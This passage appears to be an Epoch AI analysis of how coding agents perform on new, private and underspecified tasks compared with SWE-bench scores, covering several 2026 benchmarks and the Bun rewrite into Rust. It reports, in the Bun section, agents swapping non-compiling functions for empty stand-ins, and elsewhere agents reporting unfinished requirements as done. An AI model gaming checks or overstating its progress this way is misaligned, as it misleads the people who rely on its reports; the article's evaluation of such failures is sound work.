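None of the benchmarks' makers appears to have replied to Ganhotra's November article. SWE-Bench Pro V2 already does much of what the rule requires, since it reports what the engineers changed and why. OpenAI's audits do less because, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI published its findings without saying which tasks it had judged to be broken. With a list of those tasks, anyone could rescore the leading models on the 418 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI didn't find flawed, and look at how the models are passing the other 82.

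## How well do coding agents do on work they have not seen?

In the second half of 2026, several groups published benchmarks whose solutions had never been online. On these, the best agents score well below the 97% that Claude Opus 5 reached on SWE-bench Verified. Repairing SWE-bench's tests would make it a better measure of how agents handle old, public issues, but we would still learn little from it about how they handle new work.

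### New tasks in public projects

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 tasks that engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote in codebases they knew well. Each engineer took a specific version of a real project, usually a recent one, wrote a short request for a change, and then made the change to prove it was possible. They could not use any bug that someone had already fixed in public. The median request is 148 words and the median solution changes 471 lines. In one sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, the human fixes averaged about 17 lines.

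Toptal published 24 of the tasks and kept 76 private. Agents work offline and can't view the project's later history. The projects are public, so a model may have been trained on their code, but it can't have had access to the solutions.

Each task has its own list of weighted criteria, typically ten, nearly all of them checked automatically. An attempt earns partial credit for the criteria it meets. Failing an essential criterion caps the score, for example at 0.60, whatever other criteria the attempt meets. On 14 tasks, breaking a basic rule, such as a ban on changing the project's own tests, reduces the score to zero.

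Seven models attempted each task five times in October 2026. These are the top four:

| Model | Average score | Attempts with full credit | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 1 |

The difference between the top two could easily be chance. It may also be partly due to how the researchers treated attempts that hit a limit on steps or output, which they discarded and reran. Claude Opus 5.5 had 27 of these, and counting them as zeros would lower its average to roughly 64%, level with GPT-6 Astra.

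These scores are low because Toptal chose 100 final tasks that are hard for current models, so we can't read the 26.6% as the share of ordinary engineering jobs that Claude would finish. For comparison, Vrdoljak and colleagues cite DeepSWE, a set of 113 original tasks that agents either pass or fail. Four of the seven models, including both leaders, score between 71.4% and 72.3% on it. The solutions to its tasks were never in a public project either, so memorized fixes probably don't explain the higher scores.

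Unfair grading could also account for some of the difficulty. The engineers confirmed that the grader accepts a second valid solution for 35 tasks, but they didn't check the other 65. On the hardest task, which involves a compiler, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. The task may be very hard, but it would be worth checking whether the grader requires something that no one could work out from the request.

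### Private company code

A company called Specific Labs licensed code that isn't public. Its *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) covers ten tasks from businesses' working software, including an event-planning app with over 200,000 users.

One task is to fix a billing system that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses using the system set their own tax rate, some get it from an outside service, and some charge no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. If the service rejects an address, the repaired system must report it without delaying the invoice. It must also file the sale with the service once the customer has paid. The instructions leave out many details of the code, though Specific Labs says agents can find everything the grading requires.

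Eight agents each tried every task eight times, and each attempt counted as solved or unsolved. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest at 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 31.2%.

Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so Claude's score of 38.8% has a wide margin of error. The margin would be about 11 points either way if the tasks were all equally hard, and about 30 if Claude always solved some and never solved the others. Real-SWE is therefore decent evidence that the best agents often fail on private code, but poor evidence about which agent is best.

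Private tasks can also leak. Kaggle's staff would treat these tasks as leaked once Specific Labs had sent them to a closed model, and the same applies to Toptal's 76 private tasks. Such a leak matters more for the next generation of models than for these scores.

### Finding out what to build

SWE-bench gives an agent a written issue, but in a company the first job is often to find out what people want. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests this with 101 assignments, each in a different real code repository. The agent joins a simulated company with 26 colleagues, who each know only part of what it needs and sometimes contradict the written records. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent starts with a note of about 200 words and that the requirements are spread over six colleagues on average. Private tests then check the code.

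The two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 63% of the tests for new or repaired behavior. But GPT-6 Astra completed only 8 of the 101 assignments, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed only 7.

A large difference between those two measures is normal when one missing piece fails the whole assignment. If each assignment had six separate parts and the agent had a 63% chance of getting each one right, it would complete 0.63⁶, or about 6%, of its assignments, which is close to the actual result.

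When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra all the requirements at the start, it passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests, but its completion rate didn't change. This is harder to explain, because in the six-part example the same gain would raise completion to 0.79⁶, or about 24%. Most assignments may contain at least one part that the agents can't do even when they know exactly what is required, or a test that rejects correct work, as many SWE-bench Pro tasks did. Having experienced developers attempt the assignments with the same information would help distinguish these explanations.

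The agents were good at knowing whom to ask. Claude Opus 5.5 directed 93% of its first questions to the right colleague. But it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it didn't follow up when a colleague put off a question. Of the requirements that agents reported as finished, 31% failed their tests.

*Take It From Here* (2026) found similarly low rates when agents took over a project partway through. GPT-6 Astra fully delivered 4 of 37 requests and Claude Opus 5.5 delivered 2. Giving agents only the relevant part of the project's history didn't help. Total deliveries across six agents fell from 11 to 6, though these numbers are too small to show that filtering did harm.

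### Would a project accept the fixes?

An agent can write code that passes every test but that a project's maintainers would reject. In research published in March 2026, four developers who maintain projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written fixes as they would any proposed change, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The fixes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. Of the 296 fixes, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests.

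Maintainers don't always agree, so the four maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. After allowing for this disagreement, they would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Counting only accepted fixes would lower a model's SWE-bench Verified score by 24 points on average.

Some of the rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't solve the problem. The comparison was lenient because the maintainers didn't require the agents to write tests, which a project would normally expect. But it was also harsh, because each agent had only one try, while a human contributor would usually get comments and revise the code. With such comments, the agents might have fixed many of these faults.

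The other 31 fixes, which covered 27 issues, had failed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers found a valid fix for only one of those issues. This is a little surprising given how many unfair tests OpenAI's audit found. Both findings can be right, because a fix can be wrong even when the test is unfair, and 27 issues is a small sample.

### The case that headline scores mislead buyers

Leaving aside DeepSWE, the best agents finish between 8% and 39% of the tasks on the tests above, far fewer than a manager who sees a SWE-bench score of 97% might reasonably expect. SWE-bench covers the part of the job where someone has already described the problem, the change is usually small, and passing the tests is enough. Those limits are enough to explain the gap, even without memorization or flawed tests.

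*sudo L7* (2026) tested agents on the kind of work that companies give to staff engineers, who are several levels above a new hire. The strongest agents passed about half of their attempts. More than half of the criteria for passing were about something other than working code, so an agent could write a correct program and still fail for not warning about a risk or for overstating what it had done.

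Partial credit can also mislead buyers, because a payment system that is mostly correct still isn't ready for customers. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in a test of payment integrations by the payments company Stripe, the average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of attempts passed every required check.

Scores are also not a dependable guide to which product to buy, because models rank differently on different benchmarks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is within a point of the leaders on DeepSWE but scored 32.5% on Toptal's tasks, less than half of Claude Opus 5.5's score. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 17 points on Toptal's tasks but finished behind it on Real-SWE. Small samples and different agent software may account for some of these differences, but a buyer still can't rely on a single leaderboard.

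### The case that agents already do substantial work

The best evidence on the other side is the rewrite of Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it mostly in the programming language Zig and was tired of memory bugs that another language, Rust, can largely prevent. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The AI use would have cost around $165,000 at standard prices.

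Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. One copy translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and another made the corrections. The first build produced about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. They then worked through the failing tests until the whole test suite passed on all six platforms Bun supports.

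The agents needed supervision. At one point they ran commands that interfered with each other's work. Later, when Sumner asked them to make the code compile, they replaced some of the functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins. Sumner mostly fixed such problems by changing the agents' instructions rather than correcting the code by hand.

The translation is known to have broken 19 things that used to work, all of which Sumner's team has since fixed. One of these bugs came from a line that looks almost identical in both languages. Zig always runs it, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users get, so the program lost a step it needed. The translation had passed a huge test suite despite containing this kind of mistake.

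Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and used an Anthropic model that hadn't been released yet, so this isn't a neutral account. There may also be failed projects that nobody wrote about. But the result doesn't depend on anyone's grading, because the Rust version is in real use. Anthropic has shipped it inside its own coding agent, Claude Code, since June 2026, and another company, Prisma, launched a service on it. Bun's Zig code was public, but Claude couldn't have memorized a Rust version because none existed.

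The Bun port was unusually well suited to agents. They could consult the old program on almost any question about what the new one should do, and they could run its tests, which made more than a million checks, as often as they liked. In SWE-CoWork, the agents had to find out what to build and never saw the tests that graded them. These differences probably explain more of the gap in results than the difficulty of the code does. The Bun port is therefore weak evidence of how agents would do on a project with vague goals and few tests.

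There is some evidence that agents are useful with less guidance. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tested whether they could find unreported bugs by using a program, then fix them. The best agent, Grok 4.6 running in Cursor, succeeded on 59.0% of tasks, at an average of 12 minutes and $6.41 each. It didn't break any of the existing features that the test checked. An agent like that would be worth running even though it fails on about two tasks in five, because a failed attempt wastes little time or money.

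### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested agents on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The agents had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch held them to the standard it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the available credit. In February, an Epoch researcher had tried to get AI to do parts of his job, and it failed every task.

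Epoch tested six newer models in November, and Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

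These results show that headline scores can mislead buyers. The two newest models are roughly tied on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, so asking an agent to check itself wouldn't have solved the problem.

But an agent that earns about 80% of the credit on a professional's task has done a lot of the work. Whether it saves time depends on how long a person needs to find and fix the rest, which the scores don't measure. For Bun, the test suite found most of the faults. A research plan has no test suite, so someone who knows the subject has to read it closely to find the flaws, and might have been quicker writing it from scratch.

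Epoch's tasks are also a limited guide to programming ability, because many of them involve judgment or design and little code. They are more useful for judging whether agents can replace staff, and in November Epoch concluded that agents could not do so on any task it tried. Bun and the DeepSWE scores are better evidence of whether agents can fix software. They suggest that agents can do a large share of programming work when someone has made clear what the program should do.
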